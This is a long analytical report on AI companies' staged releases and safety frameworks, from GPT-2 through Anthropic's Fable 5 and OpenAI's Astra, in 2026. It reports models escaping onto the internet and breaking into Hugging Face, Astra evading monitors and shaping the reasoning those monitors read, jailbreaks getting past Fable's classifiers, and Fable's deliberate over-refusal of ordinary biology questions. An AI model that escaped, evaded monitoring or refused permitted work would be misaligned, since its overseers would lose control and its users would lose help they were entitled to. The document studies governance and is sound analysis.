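OpenAI did collect evidence between releases. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found GPT-2's text, and the scores were 6.07 out of 10 for the May model, 6.72 for the August model and 6.91 for the largest model. OpenAI treated the small final increase as a reason to release the largest model. It also reported "minimal evidence of misuse so far", but it could not see what people did with models they had downloaded, so misuse could have gone unnoticed.

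Meanwhile, other people were building copies. In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had replicated the full model and would publish it, but he changed his mind after discussions that included OpenAI. On 22 August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, computer scientists from Brown University, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI released the original eleven weeks later, when withholding it could no longer achieve much.

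OpenAI had no product to sell and was not competing with Gokaslan and Cohen for customers. The weakness of the GPT-2 release was that OpenAI itself set the pace, gathered the evidence and judged it. The Stanford survey proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access. Such a board would also help outside testers, who might otherwise worry about losing access if they published unflattering results.

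### DALL·E 2, 2022

OpenAI announced its image generator DALL·E 2 on 6 April 2022 and admitted people from a waiting list. This time the model stayed on OpenAI's servers, so the company could filter requests, inspect pictures and close accounts. In May it reported that users had made more than 3 million images. Its systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of downloaded or shared images, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flagged images as violations. OpenAI was then admitting up to 1,000 people a week.

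OpenAI's rules on faces came closest to a proper staged release. At first, users could not share photorealistic faces. OpenAI allowed this in late June, after it began rejecting uploads that showed realistic faces and blocking attempts to depict public figures. On 19 September it let people edit photographs of faces again, citing better filters. Each time, OpenAI put a safeguard in place before relaxing the rule, although outsiders could not verify that the safeguard worked.

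The general opening is harder to interpret. On 20 July OpenAI began inviting a million people from the waiting list and charging for extra pictures. Midjourney, a competing generator, had opened to the public eight days earlier. Stability AI, a London start-up, had also planned a staged release for its generator, Stable Diffusion, with a hosted version before the weights (the file of parameters that lets anyone run the model). But *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. Stability published them officially on 22 August. From then on, anyone with a good graphics card could generate pictures without any company's filters.

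OpenAI ended its waiting list on 28 September, five weeks later. It credited improved filters and what it had learned from users, and did not mention competitors. The million invitations show that it was heading for a wide release before Stable Diffusion was public. However, OpenAI had never said what level of misuse or filter performance would end the waiting list, so nobody outside the company can tell whether Stable Diffusion brought the date forward.

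### Voice Engine, from 2024

On 29 March 2024 OpenAI described Voice Engine, a model that could imitate a speaker from a 15-second recording. The company had developed it in late 2022 and already used it for the preset voices in its products, but only a small group of partners could use it to clone voices. They had to get the original speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial.

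OpenAI came closer to stating release conditions here than it had with GPT-2 or DALL·E 2. It wrote that any wide release of such technology should include a way to verify that the speaker had knowingly agreed and a list of prominent people whose voices the system would refuse to copy. It also urged banks to stop using voices to identify customers, but did not make its release depend on that.

A year later TechCrunch reported that Voice Engine was still a limited preview with no release date. In December 2025 OpenAI widened access to Custom Voices, a related feature for developers, but still limited it to customers it had approved, who must supply a recording of the speaker consenting.

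OpenAI held back voice cloning even though competitors were already selling it. ElevenLabs, for example, had offered it to the public since January 2023. Competition therefore doesn't always lead a company to abandon a staged release. But voice cloning was a minor part of OpenAI's business, and the company could still offer popular voice features with its preset voices. Holding back cloning hurt the business much less than delaying a new version of ChatGPT would have.

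### What the competitor clauses allow

Companies now use safety frameworks to make more general promises about their most capable models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the High level in one of these areas if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and the Critical level if it opens a new route. Models at the High level need adequate safeguards before release, and those at the Critical level also need them during development.

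The framework contains a competitor clause. It applies if OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if it:

- judges that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

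Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks. The article quoted "we may adjust our requirements" from OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The next sentence of the announcement gives the conditions for doing so, which make the clause narrower than the quotation suggests.

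The conditions leave OpenAI a lot of room. If its safeguards blocked 95% of dangerous requests and a careless rival's blocked 50%, OpenAI could let its own fall to 60% and remain more protective. It would also have to judge that the overall risk had not risen much, but once the rival's model was available to everyone, OpenAI could argue that its own added little risk. The only condition outsiders could easily check is whether OpenAI had made a public acknowledgement.

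Under another passage, which may matter more in practice, OpenAI's safety advisers are supposed to consider the "baseline risk from other deployments" (what rivals have released and how well they protect it) when deciding whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. A competitor's launch can therefore affect an ordinary release decision without OpenAI invoking the clause or announcing anything. This is reasonable as risk assessment, but it makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company followed a rival. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical blog post from the time, concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment", partly because of how it handled the level of assurance.

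The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had a looser provision. It described some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, because they achieve little unless every relevant company adopts them, and stated that Google's own adoption might depend on what other companies did. It set no conditions like OpenAI's for relaxing protections.

No company is known to have invoked a competitor clause. OpenAI would have to announce doing so, and it has not attributed any reduction in safeguards to a rival in its posts on GPT-6 Astra, its first Critical model. But a company can also respond to competition by rewriting its framework before it needs an exception.

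### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic revised its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in this way on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, called the revision the policy's most significant update yet.

| | Before the revision | After it |
|---|---|---|
| A model becomes dangerous before the safeguards are ready | Pause development | No general promise to pause |
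| Safeguards for the most serious risks | Requirements for Anthropic at each capability level | Plans for Anthropic, and separate recommendations for the whole industry |
| What competitors do | Requirements apply regardless, with a narrow exception | Some commitments apply only if competitors make similar efforts |
| Public reporting | Reports on whether a model had reached a capability level | Regular reports weighing risks against benefits, some with outside review |

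Anthropic still promises some things whatever its rivals do, such as not weakening its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. Its new safety "roadmaps" contain public goals that it will grade itself on rather than hard commitments. *TIME* reported that the company also promised to delay development if its leaders thought it was ahead in the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant. That promise may rarely apply, since a company can seldom be sure that it is ahead.

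The 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose the ability to do safety research. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

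Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He had been pushing for the change for about a year and thought some of the old requirements were distorting Anthropic's safety work. He accepted that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to pause regardless of what others did, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

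The old promise had an exception in a footnote to the October 2024 version, which allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The July 2026 policy omits this exception when it describes the earlier requirements as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

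Critics thought the revision made the original promise worthless. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some had concluded that no AI company's safety commitments could be trusted. He also asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic could not.

Anthropic's argument about a lone pause may well be correct, but the company could have made it in 2023, when it first published the policy and already had rivals. By its own account, the situation it now cites has "not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise because it expected that keeping it would later hurt the company. It did so openly and before breaking the promise, which is better than ignoring it. Still, a promise to pause is mainly useful in the situation Anthropic was worried about, when pausing would hurt the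 company and its rivals would not stop.

Frequent revisions make such promises harder to rely on. Anthropic published four versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2025, then five between February and July 2026.

### OpenAI's first Critical model

The strictest rule in OpenAI's framework, for Critical models, is to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The framework did not contain such a standard. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level.

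On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements and let the rest continue.

OpenAI had already paused one kind of training on its newest models for a different reason. In July, models it was testing had escaped onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

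On 18 August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the largest planned training run was still on hold and that the company would revise its framework. OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August, declared Astra to be Critical on 1 September and released it on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first announcement. The company apparently had not yet published the revised framework.

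Whether OpenAI kept its rule depends on how one reads "halt". OpenAI could argue that it specified the necessary safeguards in early August and allowed only the work that met them. There were real delays, and the new monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. But OpenAI wrote the standard only after it had the model, then decided for itself that the model met it. On a stricter reading, all development of Astra should have stopped until the company had published a standard.

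OpenAI published much more evidence for Astra than it had for DALL·E 2. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of test attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, Sol tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of runs and Astra in none. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra sometimes evaded the company's monitors when testers instructed it to, and that it was better than Sol at controlling the written reasoning those monitors read.

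The conditions for widening access were weaker. Selected organisations got Astra first, and paying customers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A small group of testers got the most advanced cybersecurity functions, and a trusted access scheme was to follow. OpenAI did not say what results from the early users would have stopped the wider release.

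OpenAI doesn't seem to have been copying a rival's launch. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described the slowdown as a reversal of roles, because Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious company. Anthropic had restricted access to its own Claude Mythos earlier in the year, and it maintained that its commitment to safety had not changed.

### Checking companies against their own words

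The most systematic study of whether AI companies keep their promises covers an older set, the eight voluntary commitments that 16 companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. These included testing models before release and protecting their weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) scored each company against a detailed rubric based on the commitments, using evidence from its public documents. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was only just over half. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting weights.

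The study measures what companies disclosed, so a company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it scores zero. A company with good documents and poor practice can score well. Readers therefore can't tell from the scores whether any company kept a promise when doing so was hard.

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, was the first model the company classed as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, the watchdog that runs the Watchtower dashboard, alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards its framework required against a model that acts against its developers' wishes. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI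 believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not, but admitted that it had no definitive test for that ability.

The text of the framework favours Midas, though not decisively. The phrase about long-range independence appears in the column describing the risk. The column listing safeguards has no such limit, and requires protection against misaligned models before any "large-scale internal deployment" of a model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI can reasonably reply that the safeguards are meant to address the risk in the neighbouring column. But it explained this reading in the safety report published with the model, although it could have corrected the framework beforehand.

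### Where the law now applies

This dispute had legal consequences because California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and prohibits misleading statements about whether they do. The law covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

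The law does not set how strict a framework must be, and companies may change their frameworks if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. A company could therefore keep or add a competitor clause and use it lawfully, but it may not break the promises it has made.

In May 2026 OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. It promises not to release a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, and its rules on accepting risk and on release make no exception for what competitors do. But those rules also leave out the earlier promise to halt development. The top tier for cybersecurity matches the older framework's Critical level almost word for word, but omits the instruction to stop. Anthropic also deals with California's SB 53 in separate compliance documents. The companies'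 best-known promises may therefore have less legal force than these more obscure documents.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its Preparedness Framework covers. The new document includes "harmful manipulation", such as election interference, because it also has to satisfy the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The effect so far is modest, since OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and prefers to monitor such risks after release.

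In September, Midas made a second set of allegations, saying that OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 in preview, GPT-5.6 and Astra without publishing the risk tiers described in the new framework (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law, and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

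The omission seems to matter little for cybersecurity, since readers can infer that a Critical model belongs in the top tier. It matters more for "loss of control", the risk that people can no longer direct a model or shut it down, because the older framework has no such category. The new framework puts a model in the second of three tiers if it matches an expert at long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection. OpenAI found that Astra sometimes evaded its monitors, which is clearly relevant to choosing a tier, but the company did not publish one. It may defend this by citing the framework's wording, which commits it to using tiers only "where appropriate and practicable".

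OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for safety standards that all the leading companies would share. Common rules would remove much of the reason for competitor clauses, because a careful company would have less to fear from careless competitors. They would also restrain OpenAI's rivals, so OpenAI has a commercial interest in them as well as a safety one.

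Two lawsuits filed in November will test how far courts can go. Four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over AI agents that had escaped their developers' control, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). California then sued OpenAI over allegedly deceptive safety claims, Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs that they had already escaped. Its first page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53, so the case may not settle what a company owes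 the public under its own framework.

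## Claude Mythos and Fable, a strict launch loosened later

In April 2026, six weeks after dropping its general promise to pause development, Anthropic gave a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected partners because it thought the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to offer to everyone. In June it released a public version, Claude Fable 5, with strict filters, and it relaxed some of them in August and September.

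OpenAI and xAI started with loose rules for Sora and Grok and tightened them under pressure. Anthropic started with strict rules but still had a chaotic launch. In Fable's first four days, the company apologised for a restriction that users could not see, then cut off everyone's access to comply with a US government order.

### The partners-only release

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not release it generally. In the system card, Anthropic attributed this decision to the model's "large increase in capabilities". *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (Willison, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview, though a general-purpose model, had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Willison thought the restriction sounded necessary.

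About 50 organisations got access through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software before attackers can use them. In June, Anthropic restated its condition for wider access, saying it hoped to offer Mythos-level capabilities to all its users once it had safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse". It did not specify how reliably the safeguards had to prevent misuse, and it left itself to judge whether they met the condition.

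On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, including organisations in power, water and healthcare. The first partners had by then found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and checking and fixing them had become the slow part of the work. Anthropic had still not released the model to the public, because a general release would need highly robust safeguards that it and, to its knowledge, all other developers "have yet to develop".

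Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public a week later.

### How Fable hands over a request

Fable 5 came out on 9 June together with Mythos 5, which went to the Glasswing partners. The two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. Dianne Penn, who runs product management at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that Fable was particularly good at keeping track of long, complex tasks.

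Fable's most visible safeguards are its safety classifiers. At launch, they screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for signs of distillation (collecting a model's answers in bulk to train another model). When a classifier flags a request, the system passes it to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. In June, a pharmacist who asked Fable about a drug's toxicity would probably have received an answer from Opus.

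For the pharmacist, this is much better than a refusal, but it protects the public only if the weaker model can't do the dangerous work itself. Axios reported that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Anthropic also trained Fable to decline some requests and kept customers' data for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many conversations.

No classifier can separate harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly, so Anthropic had to choose which mistakes to make. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of every million requests are attacks. A classifier that catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the other requests misses 10 attacks and reroutes about 10,000 harmless requests. A more sensitive one that catches 99% of the attacks and wrongly flags 5% of the other requests misses one attack but reroutes about 50,000 harmless requests. In both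 cases, nearly all the flagged requests are harmless because attacks are so rare.

Anthropic chose the more sensitive kind of classifier. It set the classifiers to flag some requests it knew were probably harmless, and called this a "safety margin". The margin also limits the damage when someone gets past a classifier, because what they reach first is likely to be harmless. Fable's margin was much larger than any earlier Anthropic model's, and the company blocked most of biology and chemistry outright.

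In Anthropic's early data, Opus took over in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average covers big differences between users, since a novelist might never notice the filters while a biologist would run into them constantly. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

### Whether Anthropic met its April condition

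On launch day Anthropic said that its safeguards were now "robust enough for a general release" and published several test results. Most concern jailbreaks, techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour at once.

| Test of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive tasks with the classifiers on | Fable made no progress | Testers did not try to evade the safeguards |
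| Outside bug bounty, over 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak | Narrower ones may exist |
| Harmful single requests, sent by an outside partner | Fable complied with none, even with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques | No long conversations |
| Brief first test by the UK AI Security Institute | Some progress towards a universal jailbreak | The institute had little time |

These are good results, although the British one is uncomfortable, because government testers were making headway after a short time and Anthropic launched anyway.

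The results are also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's reference on 2 June to safeguards it had "yet to develop". Anthropic can't have built them in the intervening week. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had moved staff from other teams in the month before launch to double the number of people working on the safeguards. Outside groups had been testing them for weeks. The 2 June wording may have been out of date when Anthropic published it.

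Anthropic's wording fits better with another explanation, that the company could meet its April condition sooner by blocking more, because the condition required reliability and did not mention precision. On 2 June Anthropic described the challenge as making safeguards that were both strong and precise. The safeguards it launched a week later were strong but, by its own admission, imprecise.

Anthropic had also become more modest about the reliability of its safeguards. It wrote at launch that completely ruling out universal jailbreaks was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make any remaining ones slow and costly enough that they could be detected before people used them at scale. This goal is realistic but less ambitious than reliably preventing misuse.

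Anthropic could reasonably argue that it had met its condition for cybersecurity. By the end of June it knew of no universal jailbreak of Fable, and in September it reported no evidence of any critical one. It was almost certain to meet the condition for biology because it had blocked nearly the whole subject. But the company wrote the condition, chose most of the tests and judged the results, and the condition was vague enough that considerably weaker results might also have met it.

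### OpenAI's releases in the same months

OpenAI was releasing competing models throughout this period, which raises the question of whether Anthropic hurried.

| 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview to about 50 partners | GPT-5.5 released |
| May | Mythos Preview still restricted | GPT-5.5-Cyber competes with Mythos |
| June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 released, then suspended | GPT-5.6 released to vetted partners |
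| July | Fable 5 returns | GPT-5.6's restriction still in the news |
| August | Biology blocks reduced on the 7th | GPT-5.6 models take over in ChatGPT on the 6th |

OpenAI had a similar division between public and restricted access. Axios reported that OpenAI gave unrestricted use of its most capable cybersecurity models only to vetted security researchers and to government and corporate partners. These models presumably included GPT-5.5-Cyber, which the software vendor blog Build Fast with AI was already treating as a rival to Mythos in May.

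OpenAI apparently limited the release of GPT-5.6 in response to an outside request. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), published by the German broadcaster DW, reports that OpenAI was asked to restrict the model to vetted partners, and the context suggests that the request came from the US government. A limited release may therefore reflect a company's caution or a government's, and customers without access can't tell which.

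Anthropic was in a hurry to release Fable. It wrote that its priority was to do so safely "as soon as we could", even if that meant safeguards that were too broad. It had good reasons to put its best model on sale. It expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company had also filed confidentially for a stock market flotation just over a week before the launch.

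None of this shows that Anthropic was responding to OpenAI. The work on Fable's safeguards had started well before June, so the release of GPT-5.6 that month can't have prompted it. GPT-5.5 came out early enough to have prompted it, but Anthropic did not cite it as a reason for launching, and no internal evidence of a link has surfaced. In August, Anthropic loosened its biology filter a day after ChatGPT's new models arrived, but it had already spent several weeks rewriting and retraining that filter.

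### Weakened answers that users couldn't detect

One paragraph in Fable's 319-page system card caused an outcry within hours. It described another restriction, on requests for help with developing frontier AI models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. Fable would answer these requests itself rather than switch to Opus, but Anthropic's safeguards would make the answers worse without notifying the user.

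Willison (2026) quoted the passage, which lists methods Anthropic might use, including altering the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity and retraining a small part of the model. He believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced such silent interventions. Anthropic argued that its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and that enforcing the rule through safeguards would avoid helping the people most willing to break it.

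Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations used Fable as much as the average customer, the limits would affect roughly 30% or more of their requests. The real share was likely lower, because AI developers probably use Fable more than average, but it could still have been enough to matter to a research team.

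The critics included people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the company "anti-science". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. He said this would advance the technology and concentrate power. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, thought restricting such abilities slowed science.

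The secrecy was a separate problem from the restriction. A user who gets a refusal can look for help elsewhere, but a user who got a poor answer from Fable about training a model couldn't tell whether the model had made a mistake, reached the limit of its ability or been deliberately limited. Anyone testing Fable on AI research would have had the same difficulty and could have published misleading results. Critics called this "secret sabotage", which is a little unfair because Anthropic had disclosed the policy in the system card, though it didn't tell users when the policy affected them.

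Anthropic backed down on 10 June, the day after launch. A spokesperson told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff," and the company apologised. In a fuller explanation, reproduced in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be more robust and takes longer to get right. The company said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly with few false alarms.

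This explanation is plausible, and it means that the change critics won had a drawback. Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the visible version. It also kept the restriction and ended only the secrecy. From that week, flagged requests about AI development would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, like flagged requests about cybersecurity. Willison welcomed the notice but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction.

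Few users can have seen the new notices straight away, because on Friday of the same week Anthropic suspended the model.

### The order of 12 June

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive under export control rules to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive applied wherever they were and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

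The Department of Commerce issued the order, according to the education company DeepLearning.AI's article *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* described it as an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI models.

The government cited national security. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the concern, but that officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify some software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) dismissed these vulnerabilities as minor and already known, and argued that other public models could find them too. The company wrote that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new frontier model releases.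 It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

On 30 June Anthropic gave a more detailed account that was slightly less favourable to itself, adding that in one case Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. But every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own small model, Haiku 4.5. The company concluded that the bypass had exposed nothing unique to Mythos.

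Anthropic is the main source for what worried the government, and it had an interest in making the order look like an overreaction. A short halt to investigate would have been defensible. Anthropic itself had warned that people could use Fable to cause serious damage without safeguards, and when a report of a bypass arrived within three days of launch, officials could not immediately know how much the bypass unlocked.

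The order they chose was poorly suited to that purpose. The reported fault was in what Fable would do for any user, so an American criminal could have exploited it as easily as a foreign one, but an export control restricts access by nationality. In practice, though, the order had the effect of a complete recall, because Anthropic couldn't tell American users from foreign ones.

The government allowed Mythos 5 to return to a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable came back on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome "a fragile truce".

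Fable returned with a new classifier, trained with government involvement, that blocked the technique in the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic admitted that the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. The company said researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

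The new classifier may have reassured officials more than it reduced any danger. It sends flagged requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just found could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. Unless Opus's own safeguards blocked the request, a user could get much the same help from the weaker model. This fits Anthropic's view that the work was already harmless, but it also means developers had to accept more false alarms for very little extra protection.

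The dispute led Anthropic to promise the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work with government testers, and computing power for government research. Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score close to zero for what it adds to existing tools. A shared scale might have settled the dispute in days if the government had trusted whoever did the scoring.

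### Whether the warnings were marketing

Nine weeks after withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic was selling Fable to anyone with an account. Axios remarked on how quickly a model too disruptive for any existing safeguards had become a public product. Critics of AI companies have long suspected that warnings about a model's dangers are advertising, because they also imply that the model is capable.

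Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, revived this charge during the row over hidden limits. He wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety "has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Ball was objecting to the limits on AI research and did not claim that Anthropic had invented the danger from Mythos.

Anthropic did not respond to the marketing charge in its posts about Fable's launch and return, but it implied an answer by maintaining that its safeguards had changed while its view of the danger had not. It still withheld the abilities that had caused the concern from Fable's public version, and it kept Mythos restricted.

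The vulnerabilities are the best evidence that the warnings had substance. Glasswing's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in real software, and Axios reported that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known vulnerability in the core of Windows. Both figures come from Anthropic, but dozens of outside organisations did the work behind the first and could have contradicted it. Anthropic also sent biologists who were paying for its most expensive public model to a weaker one, which is hard to explain if the warnings were only a sales campaign.

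However, a warning can be accurate and still help sell the product. Two months of restricted access gave Fable a reputation before anyone could buy it, and the launch coincided with preparations for a stock market listing. Anthropic may not have planned the publicity, at least at first, since the first news of Mythos came from an accidental leak of internal documents on 26 March, according to Build Fast with AI.

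The warnings also had consequences that a marketing department would not want. In April Anthropic said publicly that a model of this kind was too dangerous to release, and in June it had to persuade officials that a hole in the safeguards around such a model was routine. Both claims could be true, because the hole was apparently small, but a government that had believed the April warning had some reason to be slow to accept the June reassurance.

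### Looser filters in August and September

Anthropic launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked. It explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) that waiting for a better filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. It worried that Fable could significantly help someone build a biological weapon, and that legitimate and harmful research often look alike. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against.

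Anthropic first rewrote the rules that define what the classifier flags, describing harmless uses in detail. It then asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught dangerous requests. In the company's tests, Fable handed over about 85% fewer biology requests to another model. It could now explain a blood test or help a student with genetics. It still handed over questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, but now to a newer model, Opus 5.

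The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* called the August change a loosening. It was one for Fable's users, but it restored answers that Anthropic's earlier models had always given, such as those to a student's questions about genetics. Those models had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. The change is therefore closer to a fix for over-refusal. It is unusual because Anthropic had announced the over-refusal at launch and said it intended to reduce it.

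Anthropic published the 85% figure but not how many dangerous requests the old and new classifiers missed, so outsiders can't tell whether the new one distinguishes requests better or is simply more lenient. In August, the company described the figure as a fall in all biology-related handovers. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the announcement of the next version, described it as a fall in false alarms on elementary biology and medical questions. These are different results if many of the handovers in the first count were justified.

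In September, Anthropic loosened the cybersecurity rules themselves by allowing the public to use Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, which it had considered too ambiguous to permit with Fable 5. It still redirected requests to write exploits or to test defences by simulating an attack. People using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity filters. Part of that drop came from the new permission, so the figure doesn't measure how much more accurate the filters had become.

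The permission also supports Anthropic's claim in the June dispute that most of what the researchers had obtained was ordinary defensive work. The government had suspended Fable after researchers got it to identify vulnerabilities, and less than three months after its return Anthropic was openly offering that service. This reasoning doesn't cover the exploit code, which Anthropic continued to block for the public.

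Anthropic also relaxed its rules on data. In June it had insisted on keeping all traffic for 30 days, and had admitted that this was hurting goodwill with customers. From September, eligible businesses could use Fable with no retention, while Anthropic prepared a system that would run its safety checks on data stored by the customer. The company presented the data change, the new filters and a price cut together as responses to customer feedback. Commercial pressure clearly played a part in the loosening, although Anthropic had promised before any customer used the filters that it would narrow them.

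### Public and restricted versions in November 2026

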